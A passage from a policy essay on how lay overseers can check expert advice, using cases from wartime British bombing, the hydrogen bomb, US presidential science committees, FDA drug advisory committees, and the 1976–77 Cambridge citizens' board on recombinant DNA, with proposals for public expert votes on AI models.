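The last row applies Cherwell's rate to both estimates. With his estimate, as many as 40 million people would lose their homes in towns that held 22 million, a result that a reader who knew nothing about bombs could have questioned. The calculation doesn't account for bombs that hit houses already in ruins, which make nobody homeless. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who directed research on naval operations, thought Cherwell's estimate was about six times too high.

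Cherwell told Tizard that he had used the round figure of 10,000 partly "to save the Prime Minister the trouble of making arithmetical calculations". He added that even the bomb tonnage Tizard had estimated would be catastrophic for Germany. Tizard accepted that it would do great damage but doubted that it would be decisive. He also feared that Britain might meanwhile lose the war at sea for lack of aircraft.

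The weakest step in Cherwell's argument was his claim that losing their homes would break people's morale, for which he offered little evidence beyond signs of strain in Hull. Scientists studying Hull and Birmingham finished their report nine days after his minute. They found anxiety, but no mass antisocial behaviour and no measurable effect on health. By the end of the war, Allied bombing had made about 7.5 million Germans homeless without causing the collapse Cherwell predicted.

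Tizard sent his objections to Cherwell and to the air secretary, Archibald Sinclair, both of whom wanted the bombing. A rival expert's criticism is not much use to a lay overseer who never receives it. The government did ask a High Court judge, John Singleton, for an independent opinion on what the bombing was likely to achieve. He reported in May that he could not tell how badly German raids had hurt British production or morale, so he had nothing to measure the British plan against. His report was so vague that the head of the navy quoted it to support his own case, while the head of the air force replied that it proved nothing. Judges are used to conflicting witnesses, but much of the evidence Singleton needed did not exist.

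### Snow's lesson

The novelist and civil servant C. P. Snow made the quarrel between Lindemann and Tizard famous in lectures at Harvard, published as *Science and Government* in 1961. He traced it to 1935, when, by his account, Lindemann took half an hour to turn against Tizard's decision to give radar high priority (The Harvard Crimson, 1960).

Snow's account needed correcting. According to The Harvard Crimson, he later agreed that Lindemann might have recognised radar's importance from the start, though he still blamed him for putting his own gadgets first. The air force had received orders on 14 February 1942, six weeks before Cherwell's minute, to aim its bombing at the morale of German workers. Tizard himself told Sinclair that he did not fundamentally disagree with the policy. Langworth points out in *Frederick Lindemann* that Churchill had other scientific advisers, and argues that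 critics exaggerate the influence of a single crony. Still, Cherwell's minute reached Churchill when the navy and many members of Parliament wanted the bombers for other work, and it probably helped to save the policy.

Snow insisted that his point did not depend on Cherwell's bad judgment. Even if the adviser were the wisest scientist in the world, he wrote, "we must never tolerate a scientific overlord again". In *Scientist-Overlord*, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin (1962) objected that this would be impossible to enforce, because no constitution can stop a leader from choosing a confidant, and a leader may ignore a committee's advice. Toulmin put more of the blame on Churchill, for misjudging what Cherwell told him.

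Toulmin is right that nobody can make a leader listen to a second scientist. But it is possible to make sure the leader receives the second scientist's paper, and a leader who has seen both scientists' papers at least knows they disagree.

### The hydrogen bomb

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the nine-member General Advisory Committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether the United States should begin a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. This weapon would use an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion, and its power had no obvious limit. The eight members who met at the end of October all advised against the programme. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad. He had written that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

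The technical part of their advice was fairly encouraging. They did not know whether the bomb would work, but they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. They also warned that the bomb would need tritium, and that reactors making tritium could not make as much plutonium for ordinary bombs.

Their main objection was moral. Six members wrote that the United States should never build the weapon, because its power to destroy whole populations outweighed any military advantage. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon evil and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge. The members put these views in statements separate from the technical assessment, so a lay reader could accept the assessment and reject the rest.

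President Harry Truman asked the secretaries of state and defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, David Lilienthal, to consider whether the United States should develop the hydrogen bomb. Meanwhile, the chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy lobbied him to develop it. Truman met his three officials on 31 January 1950, for seven minutes by Lilienthal's account. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. They said yes, and he decided that the United States had no choice but to go ahead.

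The forecast was fairly accurate. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, although it used a design that nobody had thought of in 1949, and the older design turned out not to work. Truman disagreed with his advisers about whether the country should want such a weapon and how Soviet leaders would behave, not about the physics, so in that sense oversight worked properly.

The way Truman decided was less impressive. He sensibly asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, but he also needed to know what the United States would lose by waiting. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in his 1976 book *The Advisors* that the country could safely have waited for a Soviet test before starting. York had the benefit of hindsight, but Truman could have asked for a similar analysis. The committee's report was also secret, so the public could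 not examine the choice.

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings that dwelt on his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The commission gave other reasons, but scientists could easily conclude that giving unwelcome advice was dangerous. A leader is entitled to reject advice, but punishing the adviser encourages later ones to say what the leader wants to hear.

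### Eisenhower's committee

Harry Truman set up a Science Advisory Committee in 1951. It had little influence until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Dwight Eisenhower then moved it into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee and made James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, his science adviser.

The committee had about 18 part-time members, mostly university physicists, chemists and engineers, with some from industrial laboratories. The president appointed them but usually chose people his science adviser and the existing members suggested. This kept standards high but also made the committee something of a club. In the early years, many members knew each other from wartime work on radar or the atomic bomb.

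Members had clearance for secret programmes. They set up panels with outside specialists, who questioned officials, visited laboratories and contractors, and reported in confidence. Because members kept their regular jobs, they had little to lose by displeasing a president.

Eisenhower had spent his career in the army and knew how the services promoted their weapons. He needed people who could tell him when a general's technical claims were wrong, and whose budgets did not depend on the answer. His science advisory committee doubted that the army's Nike-Zeus interceptor could stop a serious missile attack, and Eisenhower declined to deploy it. Killian recalled him saying that these scientists were among the few people in Washington who seemed to be there to help the country rather than themselves. But he did not trust all scientists in this way. In his farewell address he warned that a "scientific-technological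 elite" might capture public policy, and York later said that Eisenhower had meant Edward Teller and Wernher von Braun, who promoted bombs and rockets.

In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, Eisenhower became better informed by choosing agents whose interests were close to his own. The arrangement suited him because he wanted reasons to refuse expensive projects, but a president who had already promised to build them would welcome it less.

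### Missile defence

Lyndon Johnson came under pressure to build a missile defence in the 1960s. In January 1967 he brought together the past and present presidential science advisers and the Pentagon's research directors, and asked whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work. They all said no. That September his administration announced a smaller system, Sentinel, intended mainly for a possible Chinese attack.

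Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who had both served on the president's committee, explained the problems with missile defense in *Scientific American* in March 1968. In space, light decoys travel like warheads, so radar has trouble telling them apart. An attacker could also set off a nuclear explosion high up to blind the radars, or send more warheads than the defender has interceptors. Such countermeasures were also central to the Office of Technology Assessment's analysis of "Star Wars" in the 1980s.

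In March 1969, Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would use similar equipment to protect American missile silos. Killian, York, Bethe and other former advisers testified against it in the Senate. The deputy secretary of defense, David Packard, named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky as an independent scientist he had consulted. Panofsky told senators that the two had met by chance at an airport, so even someone with no knowledge of physics could see that the review was weak.

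The critics could be careless too. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused several of them of miscalculating how many undefended American missiles would survive a Soviet attack. In 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America mostly agreed with him. The scientists he accused had declined to take part and objected that the society was judging only a narrow part of the dispute. Even so, senators were right not to assume that a former presidential adviser's numbers were correct.

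On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to block Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against the amendment. A few years earlier Congress had been pressing presidents to build missile defences, so the scientists probably changed some votes. They had help from people living near the proposed Sentinel sites, who did not want nuclear-armed interceptors next to their cities. In 1972 a treaty with the Soviet Union limited such defences. The United States completed one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, and shut it down within months of its becoming fully operational.

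### The supersonic airliner

The federal government was also paying most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner, which Boeing would build. Early in 1969 Nixon's science adviser asked Garwin to lead a panel on the project. Garwin worked for IBM, which had no stake in airliners. His panel reported in March that the plane was unlikely to succeed commercially, that it would be far too noisy around airports, and that its sonic boom would keep it from flying supersonically over land. The panel recommended that the government stop funding the plane's development.

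Nixon decided in September to continue, and the White House refused to give Congress the panel's report. In 1970 congressional committees invited Garwin, by then back on the president's committee, to testify. He said that he spoke for himself, used only public information and did not reveal what his panel had advised. He told them, in terms any legislator could understand, that the plane would make as much noise taking off as 50 jumbo jets together.

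In March 1971 the House narrowly voted to end the funding, and the Senate did the same by 51 votes to 46. Opposition to aircraft noise, doubts about the cost and the new environmental movement all played a part, so it is hard to say how many votes Garwin changed. The report came out only that August, after conservationists had sued for it. The record of the Anglo-French Concorde later supported the panel's commercial doubts. Only 14 entered airline service, and the two governments never recovered the development costs.

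Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, along with the White House science office, officially to reduce the president's staff. The advisers had helped to defeat his airliner project and could not have expected much protection from him, but that was probably not the only cause. Many university scientists also opposed the Vietnam War, and Henry Kissinger's staff had taken over much of the committee's work on arms control.

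### Confidential advice and a second principal

There is a good argument for Nixon's side. Suppose a president thinks there is a 30% chance that a project he likes is a mistake. Learning this privately would be worth 10 to him, since he could drop the project quietly, so a private review is worth 3 on average. Now suppose that a bad review is certain to reach Congress and that the embarrassment would cost him 12. The review is then worth

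0.3 × (10 − 12) = −0.6,

and he does better not to ask for one. Congress gains nothing from a right to read a report that nobody has written.

This argument is strongest while the president is still deciding. By the time Congress asked for the report, Nixon had read or ignored Garwin's advice and made up his mind. Congress then had to vote on the money without seeing the best independent analysis, which was secret. Officials could also tell legislators that the project had passed a careful review, and nobody outside could check.

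One solution is to publish the facts and keep the recommendation private. In *Soucie v. David*, the 1971 case about Garwin's report, a federal appeals court made a similar distinction between factual material and policy advice. Congress could then see noise levels and cost estimates without learning what each adviser had recommended to the president. The division is imperfect because the facts sometimes make the recommendation obvious.

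Congress could also get its own scientists, as it soon did through the Office of Technology Assessment, leaving the president's advisers free to advise in confidence. However, the new office did not have the same people or easy access to secret programmes, and an adviser who thinks the president is misleading Congress still has to choose between silence and testimony. Garwin's approach seems about right for such cases. He advised the president first, protected the confidential report, and then answered questions as a private expert. This was much easier for him because he had a job to go back to.

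### The president's council in 2026

Congress re-established a White House science office in 1976, and George H. W. Bush created the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) in 1990. Donald Trump named the first 13 members of his current council in March 2026. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) describes them as the nation's "foremost luminaries in science and technology".

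Most of the new members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) are prominent business figures. In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists and two were chief executives, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). The new list had one university scientist, John Martinis, a physicist who works on quantum computers and used to lead Google's effort to build one. At least nine of the new members were billionaires, according to Scientific American. The council can have up to 24 members, and the White House said it would appoint more.

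Many of the members make money from AI. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and Sergey Brin co-founded Google, and both companies develop frontier models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD sell chips, Michael Dell sells servers, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle rent out computing power. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. The two nuclear executives, Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard, also hope to sell electricity to data centres. Fortune (2026) noted that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman were not on the list.

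These people know a great deal about AI, and some are distinguished engineers. Eisenhower's committee also had members from industry. But Zuckerberg would be advising on rules for his own products, whereas Garwin, who advised on airliners, worked for a company that did not build them.

The council's leaders have mostly described its work on AI in terms of competition and jobs. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who co-chairs it, said its recommendations would ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. The other co-chair, Michael Kratsios, mentioned opportunities and challenges for American workers. But in October 2026, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the council. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other uses with military potential; and "model control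 and accountability". The task force has 120 days for its own work.

On accountability, the president would be asking several of the people he might regulate how strictly to regulate them. If they would recommend light rules whether or not the dangers were serious, he would learn nothing about the dangers from a report recommending such rules. They would be much more persuasive if they called for rules that would delay their own products. Rivalry may help on narrower questions, since Su has good reason to correct a false claim about Nvidia's chips, but Google and Meta have similar interests on liability and inspections.

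The president could compensate for some of this without learning any computer science. He could ask each council member to list the AI companies they have a financial interest in, and have scientists with no such interests write objections to the draft. He would then need to read the objections himself, or give them to someone who does not work for the council.

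## Public expert votes on new drugs: FDA advisory committees

Nixon could keep Garwin's airliner report secret partly because no general law governed outside advice to the executive branch. Congress passed such a law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, in 1972. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) traces the law to worries that advisory committees had multiplied and that their work was inconsistent and hard to see. In fiscal 2023 the act covered 1,021 committees.

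The *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, as published by GSA, requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". With some exceptions, the public may attend meetings, file statements, and read the committee's papers and minutes. Officials may ignore the committee's advice. They also control its agenda, since it can meet only when a federal official agrees. The balance rule is weak in practice because courts generally refuse to apply it or defer heavily to the agency, as Walters found in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*. A lawsuit under this rule over the AI executives on the president's science council, which the act also covers, would therefore probably fail.

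### How a drug committee works

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. The FDA's physicians and statisticians often reanalyse trial data patient by patient, while its outside advisers receive summaries and the agency's reviews, according to FDA's *Advisory Committees*. The lay overseers are Congress, the press and the public. They can't check the statistics, but an open vote can alert them to a possible problem by showing, for example, that ten of eleven specialists reject a claim that FDA officials support.

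A meeting usually goes like this:

1. The FDA decides to ask for advice, typically because a drug is new in kind or the decision is difficult. It chooses the members and writes the questions.
2. The company and the agency each publish a briefing paper. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) complained that these usually appear only two business days ahead, and asked for five to seven.
3. Both sides present their analysis, and members question them.
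4. Members of the public speak. Most of those who spoke between 2015 and 2023 supported approval, according to HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* (2025). Patients hoping for a treatment have more reason to come than people whom the drug might one day harm.
5. Members vote simultaneously, so that nobody can follow a colleague's lead. FDA guidance from 2008 advises against secret ballots, because the public should be able to tell which expert holds which opinion.
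6. The FDA decides, often some months later.

The discussion seems worthwhile. Canen and Iaryczower's *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024) used meeting transcripts to model how members learn from one another, and found that deliberation made their decisions significantly more accurate.

### How often the FDA follows the votes

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015, including meetings on medical devices. The FDA went against the advice 22% of the time. It was stricter than its advisers in 62 cases and more lenient in 21, according to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019). Twelve of the 21 concerned the safety of products already on sale, where advisers wanted a warning or another restriction and the FDA had not acted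 within a year. Those 12 were almost half of the 27 safety meetings in the sample.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, covered drug committees from 2010 to 2021. Their results for new drugs depend a good deal on when one looks:

| Committee's vote | FDA agreed after one year | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
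|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The second column leaves out eight votes that the committees later revisited. Among drugs that were eventually approved, the median time from vote to approval was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one. Companies may have produced better evidence in the meantime. But the FDA rarely reconvened the committee, so outsiders usually couldn't tell whether any new evidence would have satisfied the members who had objected.

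These figures may overstate the committees' influence. By November 2022 the FDA had approved 162 of the 207 drugs in the second column. If it had picked 162 at random, it would still have agreed with about 62% of the votes. It agreed with much more, 88%, but Daval and colleagues point out that members might have predicted what the FDA was going to do, or that the FDA might have organised meetings to get the answer it wanted.

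The FDA also asked for advice less often. It consulted a committee on 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 but only 6% of those it approved in 2021, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two nearly identical trials with about 1,640 patients each, and stopped both in March 2019 when an interim analysis predicted failure. A later analysis with more data found that patients on the high dose in one trial declined 22% less than patients on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. High-dose patients in the other trial declined slightly more than those on placebo.

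The head of the FDA's neuroscience office found the favourable trial persuasive, but an FDA statistician did not. For the committee's meeting on 6 November 2020, the office and Biogen wrote a joint briefing paper instead of the usual two separate ones. Citeline's *Point-Counterpoint* reports that Caleb Alexander, who sat on the committee, later called joint papers risky because of this experience.

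The FDA asked whether the favourable trial, viewed alone, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The FDA then asked whether it was reasonable, given all the other evidence, to treat this trial as the primary evidence of effectiveness. Nobody voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug by a different route, accelerated approval, which lets it accept a treatment for a serious disease that changes a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must confirm the benefit later. The FDA relied on the drug's removal of amyloid. It had never asked the committee to vote on whether this predicted a benefit, and an official had told members at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid in that way. Three members resigned. According to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication,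 one of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, said it "might be the worst approval decision that the FDA has made" in his memory.

Unlike the advisory committee, most of the laypeople who took up the matter did not need to understand the trial data. Two House committees began investigating that month. Their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), called the FDA's process "rife with irregularities". The FDA and Biogen had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year, and the FDA had not properly recorded all of them. The FDA had considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval in three weeks. It had also approved the drug for Alzheimer's patients in general, although the trials had enrolled only people at an early stage. Anyone could notice that mismatch by comparing the label with a description of the trials. The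 FDA narrowed the label a month after approval.

The price was even easier to understand. Biogen charged $56,000 a year per patient, so treating 500,000 patients would have cost $28 billion a year, much of it paid by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. In November 2021 Medicare announced that its standard premium for outpatient care would rise by $21.60 a month, and attributed about half of the increase to the possible cost of Aduhelm. In April 2022 it decided to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials. This decision did require technical judgement, though, and Medicare's medical staff reviewed the evidence under a different legal test from the FDA's, whether a treatment is "reasonable and necessary". Medicare, a second expert agency with control of its own money, probably did more to limit the drug's use than anyone in Congress. Biogen gave up the drug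 in 2024.

Congress changed the law on accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA may now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, companies must report progress about every six months, and the FDA can withdraw an approval more quickly. To see the need for these changes, legislators only had to understand that a company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might show it doesn't work. The FDA had given Biogen until 2030 to finish its confirmatory trial of aducanumab. Slow confirmatory trials of several cancer drugs also contributed to the change.

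The FDA may have been partly right about amyloid. Lecanemab, a later drug that removes amyloid, modestly slowed decline in a large trial. But this doesn't show that aducanumab worked, and Biogen ended the confirmatory trial that might have shown whether it did.

### Complaints about the committees

According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, argued in 2023 that the purpose of a committee was "not to produce gladiator votes". He wanted its advice, and thought full-time civil servants should decide on approval. A vote alone doesn't show members' reasons. One member may vote no because she wants another trial, and another because he wants a lower dose. But Public Citizen wanted the FDA to keep votes as a central feature of the meetings, and perhaps to hold more of them.

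Both sides have a point, because they have different readers in mind. An FDA scientist can learn more from the discussion than from the vote count, but a senator who can't follow the discussion needs the count to see that members disagree. The FDA can serve both by having members explain their votes, which it usually does.

Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with, because the doctors who know most about a disease have often worked on companies' trials. David Knopman, one of the three who resigned over aducanumab, had been excluded from the meeting because he had worked on one of the drug's trials. Zhang and colleagues found no association between advisers' conflicts and disagreement with the FDA, but that doesn't show whether conflicts changed anyone's vote. In 2026 GAO argued that publishing more about how the FDA manages conflicts would reassure the public.

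The aducanumab case also shows that a committee's influence depends heavily on who writes its questions. Ten members rejected the evidence they were asked about, and the FDA then approved the drug on a different basis. Requiring the FDA to return to the committee when it changes the basis for an approval would fix this, but it would add some delay.

### Fewer meetings, and doubts about the panels

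In April 2025 the FDA's new commissioner, Marty Makary, limited the role of drug company employees on the committees. The same month, the health department fired most of the staff who knew how to run the meetings, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026). The FDA held 14 meetings in 2025, down from 38 in 2024.

George Tidmarsh, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said in September 2025 that he wanted to stop holding votes on individual drugs. He considered them redundant because the FDA had begun publishing its rejection letters. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied in KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* that a letter explains a decision already made, while a meeting lets outsiders comment beforehand. The FDA also writes no rejection letter when it approves a drug it should have rejected.

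The investment bank Jefferies counted seven committee votes in 2025, and the FDA went against three of them, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. From 2020 to 2024, the FDA went against 16% of votes. Seven votes are too few to prove a change, because at a 16% rate the FDA would still go against three or more out of seven about 9% of the time.

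*FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (BioSpace, 2026) reports that no committee had considered a particular drug since July 2025, and that the FDA had scheduled two meetings on cancer drugs for 30 April 2026. In June, a panel unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had at first declined to review (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July, a panel voted against a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The FDA had cancelled a meeting on that treatment a year earlier and then rejected the treatment. If it had held the meeting, the company and patients would have learned much sooner that outside experts also had doubts.

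The return of votes is less reassuring if politicians choose the voters. Three officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new members, a job that career staff used to do. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that in July a panel narrowly favoured letting pharmacies make four peptides, a popular type of unapproved drug, despite little evidence that they were safe or worked. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., supported wider access. *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) had described the panel's membership before the meeting, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* noted that FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest. The vote count alone would have misled a layperson, but looking up the members would have given them good reason to doubt it.

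In September 2026 the FDA began a national search for new advisory committee members and called the committees a "cornerstone" of its work. Its continued support for them may depend on its leadership, which has changed repeatedly. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported another acting chief on 1 December.

### What a public vote on an AI model would need

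A committee voting on an AI model would need evidence that both the developer and government testers accept as relevant. In a drug trial, the company has to name its main measure of success in advance. AI developers and government testers could likewise agree on tests before anyone sees the scores, and each publish an analysis. Existing pre-release tests could supply some of the results. A drug stays the same after approval, but a developer can change a model or its safeguards within hours, so the vote would have to apply to a specific version. Some findings about weapons would be too dangerous to publish. The 1972 act lets an agency close part of a meeting if it gives written reasons, so members could study such findings privately and still vote in public.

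The question also has to be narrow. If the committee were asked "Is this model safe?", each member could apply a personal standard of acceptable risk. A better question would be whether the tests show that the model, with its safeguards on, raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task by less than five percentage points compared with using an internet search. Elected officials could set the five-point limit, and experts could judge whether the evidence shows that the model stays below it.

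Even this question would take a large trial to answer. Suppose that 10% of novices succeed using the internet alone and that the model doesn't raise that rate. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 450 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of showing that any increase is below five percentage points. Developers release models too often to run such a trial for every version, so the committee might have to review only large advances.

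Finding impartial members would be difficult but probably not impossible. Many AI researchers work for developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access to models. But the question about novices mostly calls for biologists and statisticians, and few of them have a stake in an AI company. A panel on whether a model might evade human control would be harder to fill, because more of the relevant experts work in the industry. Employees of rival developers could answer questions at such a meeting without voting.

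Finally, an official with power over the release would have to respond to the vote. Congress could require that official to publish reasons for going against the committee, and to reconvene it if those reasons rest on evidence its members haven't seen.

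## A citizens' board rules on genetic research: Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 to 1977

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a group of residents, none of whom had done biological research, to question specialists and advise whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could go ahead with a new kind of genetic experiment. This gave the residents the advisory role that specialists have at an FDA committee meeting, where laypeople only watch.

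### Scientists raise the alarm

In recombinant DNA research, biologists join pieces of DNA from different organisms. They might splice a gene from an animal virus into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides. Most biologists used *Escherichia coli* because they knew it best. It also lives in the human gut, so people worried that an altered strain could escape and infect someone.

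Biologists were the first to worry about the hazards of this research. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) describes a 1971 plan to insert a virus that causes tumours in some animals into *E. coli*. Another scientist objected, and the experiment never took place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0* reports that biologists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. In July 1974, a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on two types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria resistance they did not already have and linking animal virus genes to plasmids.

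About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and agreed on terms for resuming the work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned these terms into guidelines, issued on 23 June 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, rated P1 to P4, and weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside them. The guidelines applied only to research that the NIH paid for, so companies could ignore them.

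### The dispute over Harvard's laboratory

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second most secure kind, with air locks and safety cabinets. Scheffler (2025) found in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the university announced a public meeting about it in the classified advertisements of a local paper, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came. But some of Harvard's own biologists thought the laboratory unsafe, and worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to an internal review. On 8 June 1976 the Boston Phoenix put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. This was a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, and it worked because people inside the university were free to talk.

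Mayor Alfred Vellucci called hearings for 23 June and 7 July. Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) includes recordings of them. Vellucci asked the scientists to guarantee that there was no risk at all, which they could not honestly do. Councillor David Clem asked a better question. When the Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne said that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism, Clem asked what he would do if he did produce one. Ptashne replied that this was extremely unlikely, and Clem pointed out that he hadn't answered the question.

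Clem said afterwards that he could not evaluate the scientific risk, so he had looked at how scientists wrote the safety rules. A councillor is well qualified to do that. The MIT biologist Jonathan King had told the council that the people doing the experiments had written the guidelines, which was "like having the tobacco industry write guidelines for tobacco safety". Vellucci used a cruder method, saying he would side with those who objected because Nobel Prize winners disagreed. If a mayor always followed that rule, one dissenting laureate could stop any research.

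The council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted to create the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and later extended the moratorium while the board worked.

### Choosing the members

The city manager chose the board. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained that he had decided against a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He had also decided against a panel of scientists, since scientists were the ones disagreeing and it would be hard to find any without a settled opinion. He appointed nine residents instead:

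| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| Francis Comunale | Physician, the city's commissioner of health and hospitals |
| John Brusch | Physician certified in infectious diseases |
| Constance Hughes | Public health nurse and social worker |
| Sister Mary Lucille Banach | Nun, secretary to a hospital's board of directors |
| William LeMessurier | Structural engineer |
| Sheldon Krimsky | Associate director of an urban and environmental policy programme at Tufts University |
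| Daniel Hayes | Businessman, former mayor |
| Cornelia Wheeler | Former city councillor who had chaired its health committee |
| Mary Nicoloro | Member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee |

Comunale was the first chairman, but he gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. That left four men and four women voting, with Hayes as chairman.

The board was less of a lay group than is often assumed. No member was a molecular biologist, but the board had to decide whether bacteria might escape and make people ill, and Brusch probably knew more about that than many people who spliced genes. LeMessurier was used to asking how structures fail. The board's record is therefore better evidence of how a mixed group with a few people from related fields would perform than of how randomly chosen citizens would.

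Sullivan asked the board only whether research at the P3 level could harm public health in Cambridge. The board could hire consultants, see laboratory plans and ask for reports from the universities' own safety committees. It could not compel anyone to answer, but the universities had good reason to cooperate because they wanted the moratorium to end.

### A hundred hours

The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The Senate's six AI hearings in 2023 took about 15 hours and had 21 witnesses. The Cambridge board spent about five times as long hearing testimony on one type of experiment. It averaged up to about two hours per witness, compared with about 43 minutes in the Senate.

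Members acted as a citizens' court, hearing from scientists on both sides, NIH officials and laboratory technicians. In a 2026 retrospective, Cambridge Day compared them to a jury and wrote that the research's supporters had the more polished argument and most of the existing data. The board said the research must be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". This put the burden of proof on the scientists who wanted to do the experiments, whereas in a criminal trial the standard protects the accused. Taken literally, it would probably have meant a ban, but the board seems to have treated it as a reason to add precautions until the remaining doubts were small.

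Krimsky described the members' reasoning in comments that Park and Thacher published. The members noticed that many assurances of safety rested on analogy, evolutionary theory or a small amount of data, and some doubted that results obtained under ideal conditions would hold in a busy laboratory. They did not need to know more biology than the witnesses to ask whether anyone had tested each claim, and under what conditions.

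All the members, not just the doctors and the engineer, helped draw up the list of unresolved questions. The verdict was unanimous, but one member compared the process to a jury whose members wear one another out. Unanimity reached that way is less informative than eight separate opinions would have been.

### What the board recommended

In January 1977 the board advised the city to allow P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions:

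- Every P3 experiment had to use bacteria of at least the "EK-2" grade, a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory.
- Laboratories had to watch for the survival and escape of altered organisms and monitor their workers' health.
- The universities' safety committees had to include a representative of the laboratory technicians, and workers had to have safety training, as the National Library of Medicine notes.
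- A new city committee would oversee all of this work.

The board also asked the federal government to keep a register of laboratory workers, so that researchers could detect illnesses that took years to appear. It asked for the federal rules to be extended to companies as well. The board had found a gap in those rules that had no basis in biology, since an organism is equally dangerous whoever pays for the experiment.

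The council adopted the recommendations in February. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci first proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined a unanimous vote for the ordinance. The ordinance created a five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee and prohibited experiments too dangerous for a P3 laboratory with EK-2 bacteria. Unlike the NIH guidelines, it also covered privately funded work.

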